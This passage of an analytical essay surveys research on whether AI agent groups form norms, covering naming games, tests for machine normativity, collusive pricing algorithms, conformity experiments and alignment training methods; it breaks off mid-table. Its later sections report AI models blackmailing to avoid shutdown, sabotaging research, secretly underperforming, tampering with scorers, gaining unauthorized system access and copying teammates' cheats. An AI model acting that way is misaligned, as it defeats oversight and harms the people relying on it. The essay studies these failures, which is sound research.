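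A better test for a built-in aversion would change the norm and keep the payoffs the same. Experienced agents could start taking the forbidden apples while the newcomer watched. If the newcomer simply disliked taking apples, it would still leave them alone, but if its restraint depended on the norm, it would start taking them too. In the worked example, seeing one apple taken was enough to change the newcomer's behavior when its belief had only just passed the threshold. Most people would probably need more evidence before giving up a norm.

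## Language models that settle on a shared word, and whether that is a norm

Oldenburg and Tan's newcomers came to agree on rules because their designers had built them to look for rules. Groups of language models can also reach agreement, although nobody built them to do so. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), pairs of agents scored points by choosing the same letter, and each group ended up using a single letter. Whether that letter is a norm depends on the definition, and a definition from 2026 comes with tests that researchers can run on any group of agents.

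### The naming game

The game has 24 agents and ten letters. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its own last five meetings, and its goal is to collect as many points as it can. The instructions describe a game with one partner and do not mention a group.

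Let p be the share of the other agents that use a certain letter. An agent that chooses this letter can expect

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

points. At the start, each letter has a share of about one tenth, so the agent loses 35 points on average. Once more than a third of the group uses a letter, choosing it brings a gain. The most common letter is always the best choice, whichever letter it is.

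Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by round 15, while those running on the older Llama 2 took longer. If a round means 24 meetings, as in the team's later work, each agent had taken part in about 30 meetings by then. Groups of 200 agents converged in a similar number of rounds.

The payoffs treat all letters alike, yet some letters won far more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues studied this with just two letters, Q and M. They also added committed agents, which always use the letter that the group has not adopted, and counted how many it took to convert the group:

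| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Agents with an empty record had no clear preference, but the groups mostly settled on M. Claude may be an exception, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

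The preference for M appears only once agents have some history, so a test of single agents with empty records would have missed it. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, but after two failures they favored M. An agent that had tried M and then Q without success chose M next 85 percent of the time. One that had tried Q and then M chose Q only 45 percent of the time, although the two situations differ only in the names of the letters. Each small advantage for M makes later matches on M more likely, and the group eventually settles on M.

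Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which a committed minority of about 25 percent could overturn a convention. The figure for Claude was similar, at 21 percent. For the Llama models, the number depended mainly on which letter the group already used. One committed agent in 48 was enough to move Llama 3 from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q on their own. Replacing M in a Llama 2 group required two thirds of the agents to be committed.

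### Do the models already know the game?

The models may have behaved this way because their training data described such games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the setup reminded them of any theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. The groups could therefore be reproducing published findings rather than agreeing spontaneously.

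In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that every model they asked answered as if it were facing a single partner. The models recommended locking in the first letter that matched. If the agents had followed this advice strictly, different pairs would have locked in different letters and the group would not have converged.

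This reply is convincing about the letter the group settles on, because a model could not have learned from a textbook that M is a better choice than Q. It is less convincing about the agents' readiness to coordinate, because they may well have picked that up from their training data. That would not prevent the shared letter from being a norm, since people also learn from others that coordinating is useful.

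### Three tests for a norm

The shared letter fits Lewis's account of a convention because any other letter would have worked just as well. Bicchieri would not call it a social norm, since nothing suggests that the agents think anyone ought to use it.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on what agents think. They start from the idea of a normative regularity, which researchers introduced to study animals. It is a shared pattern of behavior kept in place by how members of a community react to those who follow or break it. For this to happen, agents must be able to affect one another, they must act as if they had something at stake, and others must be able to improve or damage it. Anagnou and Salge add that a norm must be somewhat arbitrary, so that similar communities can end up with different ones. This gives three tests:

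1. Does behavior become more alike across the group?
2. Does the regularity disappear when agents can no longer affect what others have at stake?
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different behavior?

The second test excludes patterns that come from the surroundings. For example, all the animals in a dry region may drink at the same water hole because there is no other. A pattern that passes this test still counts as a normative regularity if members of the same community used to maintain it, as when people keep following an internalized norm after the penalties have ended.

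The third test excludes patterns that social pressure always drives to the same outcome. Anagnou and Salge's example is the race between trading firms to react first to price changes. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Each firm invests in speed because its rivals do, but every market of this kind moves toward the highest speed technology allows. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding.

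The conclusion that the naming game with ten letters produces a norm is based on three reasons: agents converge on a letter, they can affect one another's scores, and different runs end with different letters. The first and third are results, but the second is a judgment based on the game's design, because nobody removed the scoring to see what would happen.

The agents might have converged without any incentive, as language models did in other experiments that Flint Ashery and colleagues mention. To test this, researchers could run the game without points from the start. If the agents still agreed on a letter, their agreement would come from copying, and the payoffs would not be maintaining it.

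It is also unclear whether the agents react to violations. When one agent departs from the group's letter, the program takes 50 points from both players, including the one that conformed. The conforming agent does nothing extra to punish the other. This differs from a scolding, or from the beam in the berry world, which an agent has to aim at an offender.

### Why large groups always reach the same word

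In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how the outcome depends on group size. They used pairs of words such as "short" and "tall" and four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Running thousands of language models would have been too expensive. With two words and a memory of five meetings, however, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so they extracted each model's probability of choosing each word for every record, and then simulated agents that drew from these probabilities.

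The same word won more often in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 percent in the smallest groups to 100 percent in the largest. Above some threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for one pair of words in Llama 3.1 and about 10,000 for another pair in Qwen's QwQ-32B. Large Llama groups never reached agreement when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

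In a small group, a word that gets lucky in the first few meetings can fill most agents' records before the other word recovers. In a large group, such accidents average out. Let x_k be the share of agents that have record k, and P_k(i, j) the chance that an agent with record i ends up with record k after meeting an agent with record j. For a very large group,

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

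where the sum runs over all pairs of records. The first term stands for agents that leave record k, and the sum for agents that arrive at it. Nothing in the equation is random. All agents start with an empty record, so every large group follows the same path and ends at the same word.

By the third test, the agreed word is then social scaffolding and no longer a norm. The two-letter game in the earlier study already seems to fail this test for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, because all 40 groups settled on M. (Forty runs cannot rule out that Q would win in up to about 7 percent of cases.)

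Oddly, this definition implies that a group of 20 can have a norm but a group of 20,000 cannot, even though the agents, the points and the way each agent responds to a mismatch are the same in both. For some pairs of words, Flint and colleagues found that agreement on the losing word would also be stable. A large group that started with that word would keep it, much as Sweden kept driving on the left until 1967. Anagnou and Salge do not count such an alternative unless groups can reach it from similar starting conditions.

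The third test may also exclude some human norms. Suppose that every human community came to forbid killing one's neighbors. The prohibition would clearly be a norm, but it would fail the test because no community settled on anything else. Anagnou and Salge could reply that communities differ in whom the rule protects and which exceptions it allows. But then whether the prohibition passes depends on how much detail researchers use to describe the behavior. Arbitrariness is good evidence of a norm, but it seems too strict as a requirement.

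### Sellers that punish price cuts

Programs that set prices offer a clearer case of agents reacting to a violation. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Calvano and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which reinforcement learners repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The learners kept their prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war.

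The prospect of a price war can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that week, but the price war that follows leaves both with 2 a week for the next three weeks. The seller that cut its price earns 21 over the four weeks, compared with 40 if it had kept the high price. If the other seller couldn't respond, undercutting would earn 60.

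The high price is a regularity, and the threat of a price war gives each seller a reason to maintain it. For the second test, researchers could hold one seller's price constant and see whether the other begins to undercut it. The algorithms would have to keep learning during the test, or they would carry on as before, like the trained berry agents in an empty room. The third test gives a clear result, since prices varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings, depending on the history of the particular algorithms.

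| Case | Do members react to deviations? | Do runs end differently? | Result under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game, 24 agents and ten letters | Their choices affect each other's points | Yes, though some letters are favored | Norm |
| Naming game, very large groups | The same | No | Social scaffolding |
| Pricing algorithms | Yes, with price wars | Yes | Norm |
| Race for trading speed | Slower firms lose profits | No | Social scaffolding |

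The pricing algorithms pass the test even though they have no language in which to state a rule, and their "norm" harms every customer. Boyd and Richerson argue that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior, so such cases are to be expected.

### Siding with a scripted majority

A single model can also appear to conform to a group that does not exist. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the actors. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted this experiment to four small open models. The prompt listed answers attributed to earlier participants before the model gave its own. The factual questions were all ones the model had answered correctly on its own.

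All the models sometimes switched to the wrong answer, and they did so more often when more participants had given it. When the participants gave random answers instead of agreeing, adding more of them made little difference. Models were also more likely to switch when they were less confident at the start. Across 57 subject areas, Llama 3 tended to conform more where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78).

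Part of this effect may come from repeating the answer rather than from the group's opinion. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list with a single sentence stating that all earlier participants had chosen B. The models conformed much less, although the sentence conveyed the same information.

Newer models still conform, but more selectively. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word. They asked each question 100 times, first without other answers and then with invented participants who all chose the word that the model had chosen less often. With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group changed as follows:

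| The group's word, compared with the model's favorite | Average increase |
|---|---|
| A word the model also used by itself | 49 points |
| A word it never used, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never used, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never used, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words that the models also used by themselves, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models followed the group mostly where its answer was defensible, whereas Asch's participants accepted answers that were plainly wrong. Following the group is often a sensible way to choose between two good words. The experiment did not include factual questions, so it cannot show whether the same models would give up a correct answer.

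### Named and secret ballots

People may follow a majority because they think it is better informed or because they want its acceptance. Psychologists call the first informational conformity and the second normative conformity, although normative conformity doesn't require a norm in the sense used here. Zhu and colleagues could not separate the two because most of their questions had a correct answer.

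*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a question with no correct answer. A model takes part in a meeting of 20 people who vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. It is told that it prefers the apple and that the colleagues it has asked prefer the banana. In one version of the prompt, the ballot is secret; in the other, everybody will see how each person voted.

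Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public. The public ballot hardly affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed more when the vote would count in its performance review or when it would keep working with the same people. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to none of these changes. Five models also conformed more when the prompt said that the colleagues had seen the room, which is a reason to trust their judgment.

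The secret ballot, like the broken traffic camera, removes observation. A model that believed it had a duty to vote with its team would do so in secret too. The models that changed their vote when it became public were responding to the prospect of approval or disapproval, or at least behaving as people in a story about such a meeting might. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the meeting was only described to the models.

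Bito and colleagues also compared how the larger Llama 3.1 model's internal activity changed when the ballot became public and when the colleagues in the prompt gained information. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. This could mean that the model processes the two kinds of conformity differently, or only that the early layers registered the different wording the prompts used for the two situations.

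### Stakes that come from training

Siding with a scripted majority fails the second test because the other participants are lines of text, which cannot respond to the model or affect anything it might care about. The model was not promised any points for agreeing, either. Anagnou and Salge attribute its behavior to an "emulated stake", meaning that the model acts as if something mattered to it because it learned from text written by people to whom it did matter. They call the resulting conformity an "emulated regularity" because people maintained the pattern among themselves and the model reproduces it without that maintenance.

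Emulated stakes are harder to predict than stakes that a prompt supplies, such as the points in the naming game, and Anagnou and Salge argue that they matter more outside the laboratory. For example, a company may tell a purchasing agent only to "get a good deal". If the agent also tries to help the supplier, that tendency comes from its training. When many such agents trade with one another, their habits could become norms that nobody chose.

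The evidence for emulated stakes is uneven. Anagnou and Salge say that an agent has a stake in something if its behavior changes when that thing is under threat. Zhu and colleagues' experiment included no such threat, and the effect of repetition suggests that some of their models were partly just continuing a pattern. Anagnou and Salge also cite a study in which language models preferred product descriptions written by language models more often than human raters did. This shows a preference, but not a stake that others could use to influence the models. The votes in Bito and colleagues' study are better evidence because they changed with the social consequences.

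### Is fine-tuning a form of social control?

If emulated stakes come partly from people rewarding the answers they like, then fine-tuning looks like a form of social control. Anagnou and Salge accept that it is a social way of maintaining behavior, but an unusual one. Someone who trains a dog with treats relies on the dog's existing appetite, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model also creates its stake, because the model's only stake during training is the reward it is given. That reward is gone once the model is in use, so other agents can then maintain the behavior only if the model responds to their reactions.

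Social control in the full sense is also mutual. Raters can correct a model, but the model cannot hold them to the rule in return. A driving instructor's relationship with a pupil is similarly one-sided, though the pupil will eventually be able to correct the instructor.

The reward ends with training for a single model, but users' reactions to that model may still shape its successor. OpenAI trained the flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Over several versions, such reactions can keep a behavior in place, even though no user intends to enforce anything.

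### Reasoning models and the common pool

The second test is easier to apply when agents can punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game like the one in Valencia. Each agent received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds, and the program multiplied the common pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, each agent had 20 more tokens and could spend one to give another agent one token or to take three away.

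If all seven agents are in the same group, a contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. An agent that contributes nothing therefore saves about 15 tokens. If the other six spend one token each to punish that agent, it loses 18 tokens, which makes free riding unprofitable.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 |
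| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and all five contributed less than the other models. The researchers based their design on an earlier experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

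The title's suggestion that reasoning corrupts is harder to support. The models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and in the one direct comparison, o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more. But contributions at high effort varied widely, with agents giving at least 15 tokens in 66 percent of cases and at most 5 in 30 percent.

The cooperative models also rarely punished. They mostly gave rewards, and GPT-4o never punished. Three of the four chose the group with sanctions almost every time, so we cannot tell whether they would have contributed as much without sanctions.

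*Avalon-M1* (2026) makes that comparison for a newer model, which was rewarded in training for a group's results. The paper reports how a small version of the model played a public goods game at different stages of training. When agents could punish one another, they contributed 94 to 97 percent of their tokens throughout. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81 percent after 100 training steps and fell to 31 percent at step 150. At that stage, high contributions would pass the second test, because they depended on whether others could punish free riders. Later versions wrote longer reasoning but coordinated less, although they did not appeal to self-interest more often.

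Other recent results differ. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish did not raise contributions at any model size tested, whereas it raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. Agents that contributed more were punished more, and free riders retaliated against their punishers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several providers and generations and finds no common trend in cooperation. Newer models are therefore not uniformly more or less cooperative than those in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and reasoning ability does not by itself predict how much a model contributes.

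### Norms without norm adoption

The definition's main advantage is that researchers can apply it without knowing how an agent works. They could take records from real systems, replay a situation with no means of reward or punishment, and see whether the pattern persists. Anagnou and Salge sensibly warn researchers to measure what agents do, because a language model may apologize for a violation and then repeat it.

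But a group can also have a norm that most of its members don't follow. The first test requires a regularity in behavior, so it would miss a seat-belt rule that most drivers ignore, even if they all know the rule and criticize one another for breaking it. It would also miss the norm of reciprocity among the starving Ik for the same reason.

But a group can pass all three tests even if none of its agents has adopted the norm. The pricing algorithms respond to lost profits, and the agents in the naming game choose the letter they expect to match. Both could do this without a normative belief. Anagnou and Salge leave the inner workings to a second step, in which researchers trace the agents' stake to the prompt, fine-tuning or pre-training. That would explain what the agents stand to gain or lose, but not whether they conform because they take the norm to be in force. The naming game cannot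 show whether agents conform for the reward or because of the norm, since the letter in force always brings the highest reward.

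## Training a language model on conduct or on the reasons for it

Developers can investigate why a language model conforms by training it either on examples of good conduct or on explanations of why the conduct is good, then testing it in situations the training did not include. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2026 and found that training on explanations carried over better. It is less clear whether the model adopted the reasons or merely benefited from more varied training.

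### From examples to written rules

Fine-tuning on sample answers shows a model which requests to refuse but leaves it to guess the rule behind the refusals. In December 2024, OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason over the rules themselves. It has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning about them before it answers.
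2. A second model, which also has the rules, judges the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
3. The researchers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it has to recall the rules by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for answers that the judge considers consistent with the rules.

OpenAI reported that these models resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. Training in English carried over to other languages. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research used the same method to reduce covert actions, such as secretly doing badly on a task. The o3 model's rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in tests that differed from the training.

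Deliberative alignment mainly teaches a model to find and apply the right rule. The model may not know what the rule is for, like the child in Castelfranchi's example who brushes his teeth because his mother says so. The next step was to train a model on the rule's purpose as well.

### Four kinds of training data

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to correct a failure that Anthropic had reported the year before. Models from several developers had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. Two other dilemmas gave the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

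The researchers now think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chats in which the model answered a user without tools. When it had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, probably including science fiction in which AI systems misbehave. In the sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character.

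The most direct remedy was to train on cases like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical option. For other versions, they gave the model writing the answers extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty, stay within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, as OpenAI had done with its safety rules.

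The AI behaves well in both kinds of transcript, but the extra instructions made it discuss its obligations at greater length. In a transcript written without them, an AI that inspects damaged ships' propellers weighs its goals, then briefly rejects sabotaging a rival system. In one written with them, an AI that could alter performance data notes that doing so would be falsification, objects to the unfair comparison that tempted it, and decides to raise the matter openly.

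In another set of data, the user rather than the model faces the dilemma, and the model gives advice. One invented user protects a power grid from hackers. Staff must approve any automatic defense that might affect more than 10 percent of the network, a rule adopted after one such defense cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks why the earlier outage happened, proposes automatic action only where the effects are small and reversible, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

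Claude wrote the documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should think and act, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some are neutral or critical, and none contains sample conversations for the model to continue. The model learned to predict this text as it does in pre-training. The researchers also trained it this way on stories about AI systems that behave well. Many of the later stories describe ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator who explains what the AI is thinking and how it stays calm or sets limits. The stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other dilemmas.

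### Scores on the dilemmas

The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct in the three dilemmas after different kinds of training. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, selected for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
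| The same, in a larger amount | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

Training a model on ten thousand examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation as in the test removed less than a third of its misconduct. Selecting the examples with a model that predicts human ratings worked even worse, and that kind of signal can also teach flattery. Adding ethical reasoning to the same kind of cases removed most of the misconduct. Training on examples of advice, which never showed an AI facing such a choice, worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases while using one twenty-eighth as much text.

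The last row shows what happened without the step in which Claude rereads each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it to fit better. Without this step, the advice hardly helped. Leaving out the step that improved the users' questions instead raised misconduct only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error.

For the documents and stories, Kutasov and colleagues started from models that had learned to predict text but had received only generic fine-tuning, and these blackmailed far more often. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. Training on a large set with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. We cannot rank the methods by these figures, although they are worse than those for the advice, because they come from a different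 starting model and from the blackmail dilemma alone.

### Which training carried over

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which looks for a broader range of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test dilemmas nearly eliminated misconduct in those dilemmas but did not reduce it in the audit. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audit, ahead of models trained on ten or nearly thirty times as many tokens of test-like cases.

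The effects of the documents also carried over to a lightweight version of the audit. Models trained on the documents and then on high-quality sample answers improved on every measure, and they kept this advantage through a later round of reinforcement learning. The evidence for stories alone comes from the dilemmas, though these were already unfamiliar to a model that had read about AI systems handling awkward conversations.

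Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on cases like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on cases like the test. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. Still, the example illustrates how training on such cases can raise the score without fixing the underlying problem, which developers then have one less way to notice.

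### Why the constitution keeps some firm rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) takes a similar approach. Most of the document explains what Claude should take into account, because Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to find the best action in cases a rule would not anticipate.

Anthropic also expects unexplained rules to generalize badly. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might learn more generally to put protecting itself before meeting people's needs.

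The exceptions are a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. For these, Anthropic prefers predictable conduct to case-by-case judgment, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose that in 10,000 requests about dangerous materials, a model using its judgment would wrongly help 5 people, while a model with a firm rule would wrongly refuse 200. If wrongful help does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the rule causes 200 units of harm and judgment causes 5,000. Judgment would be far better for questions about cooking or contract law, where the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad.

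A firm rule also protects a model against persuasion. If a model decides each case on its merits, someone who wants help with a weapon can try one argument after another, and only one has to work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to keep to a hard constraint even when an argument for crossing it seems compelling, and accepts that this may occasionally be the wrong choice.

Anthropic gives reasons for the hard constraints too, and hopes that Claude will agree with them. But these reasons do not allow exceptions, and a hard constraint remains in force regardless, like an obligation in Hart's sense. So a model that followed the whole constitution would need to be able to adopt a few norms as norms, and elsewhere to work out what the purpose of the guidance requires.

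### Evidence that training still generalizes poorly

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, now spends much of its time investigating their misconduct. Recent cases include cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

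A model that has learned to discuss its obligations fluently can use the same skill to excuse itself. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests deliberately run without some of the models' usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which is finding arguments for what one was going to do anyway. Before the training on advice, models that chose blackmail in the dilemma about Kyle also gave reasons, for example that shutdown would end their ability to serve their goal.

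The two Anthropic publications are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training, and the best of them can still leave much misconduct in place. They warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Lindsey's remark also does not apply to every attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In each case the researchers knew which fault they wanted to remove and could measure it, whereas giving a model a good character is a much less definite task.

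Cheating is a useful indication of how far current models have come, because developers clearly don't want it and agents meet many opportunities for it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. An agent may, for example, tamper with the program that scores its work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates in early December 2026 include the following:

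| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in the table mean little. The large ones show that frequent cheating is avoidable. The companies behind deliberative alignment and *Teaching Claude Why* have the lowest rates, but training on rules and reasons may not be the cause, because companies also differ in their reward signals, monitoring and training tasks. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic presumably explained its reasons to both.

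An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may also cheat more when working with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Most of those that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94 percent when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

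If others accept an act of cheating, that is some evidence that the group permits cheating, so an agent looking for the local norm might reasonably copy it. Rejection is evidence that the group doesn't permit it, so copying cheating that others rejected looks like the over-imitation of the newcomers in *Reading the Room*. We would not expect this from an agent that understood why cheating is wrong.

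### Two ways to read the main result

On one reading of *Teaching Claude Why*, the model learned reasons for good conduct, such as that blackmail is wrong because it uses private information to coerce someone, and these reasons now guide what it does in cases it has never seen. Kutasov and colleagues lean toward this view when they write that teaching the principles behind good behavior can be more effective than demonstrations alone. On the other reading, an explanation is just more text that connects the desired conduct with more words, topics and situations, so a new case is more likely to resemble something in the training data.

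The best evidence for the first reading comes from comparing the two sets of test-like cases. Both sets contained the same kind of situations and the AI behaved well in all of them, but misconduct fell to 15 percent with one set and about 3 percent with the other. The result was similar when the researchers repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each set. A wider range of situations therefore cannot explain the difference. The result for unrevised advice suggests the same, because the final rewrite changed the answers but not the users' dilemmas.

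But these comparisons changed more than the reasons. An instruction to be transparent and defer to humans affects both what an AI proposes to do and how it justifies it. The propeller inspector only declined to sabotage its rival, while the AI with the performance data also planned to report the problem. Rewriting advice to fit the constitution may also have replaced bad recommendations with good ones. The training data contained only the explanations that a user would see, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. The model learned to produce a justification along with the right conduct, but this does not show that the justification causes the conduct.

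Other results support the second reading. The researchers took ordinary safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The tools didn't help with the request, and the researchers didn't add an explanation of why it was harmful. Performance on the dilemmas still improved slightly but significantly faster. Blackmail also kept falling as the researchers added more documents, up to 350 million tokens. Variety and quantity evidently help even when the reasons stay the same.

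Kutasov and colleagues have evidence that the models learned more from the documents than how to recite a text. Models that remembered the constitution better also gave answers more in keeping with it and blackmailed less often. We would expect this correlation if the models had understood the content. However, the models had received different amounts of the documents, and a larger amount could have improved all three scores separately.

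After training, the models also answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. This is evidence that the reasons had not fully become the models' own. A person can describe a club's rules accurately without accepting them, as Hart's observer describes the habits of drivers. The trained models seem to have been partly in this position, able to report the values of a character called Claude more readily than they adopted them.

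A third possibility is that a model picks up traits from the model that wrote its training data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies how Google's Gemini acquires certain traits during fine-tuning, including blackmail in the same dilemma. Removing examples that displayed a trait often failed to remove the trait. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers got rid of the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. Some feature of the answers passes on the tendencies of the model that wrote them, but the researchers do not yet know which feature.

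This could account for the disappointing effect of the first set of test-like cases. If Claude wrote the transcripts and was itself prone to act unethically, selecting the good ones would not have removed whatever carries that tendency. Giving the writer the constitution, or instructions to follow society's rules, in effect makes it a different teacher, and the model may have inherited that teacher's disposition without learning much from its arguments. Researchers could check this by deleting every sentence that gives a reason from the well-instructed writer's answers. If training on the shortened answers worked as well, the reasons would not have been responsible for the improvement.

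### What each reading predicts

The power grid rule makes the predictions easier to compare. Suppose an AI agent now runs the defenses and has learned to get approval before affecting more than 10 percent of the network. Suppose also that the rule's only purpose is to prevent accidental outages.

| Situation | If the agent has taken on the reason | If explanations are only broader data |
|---|---|---|
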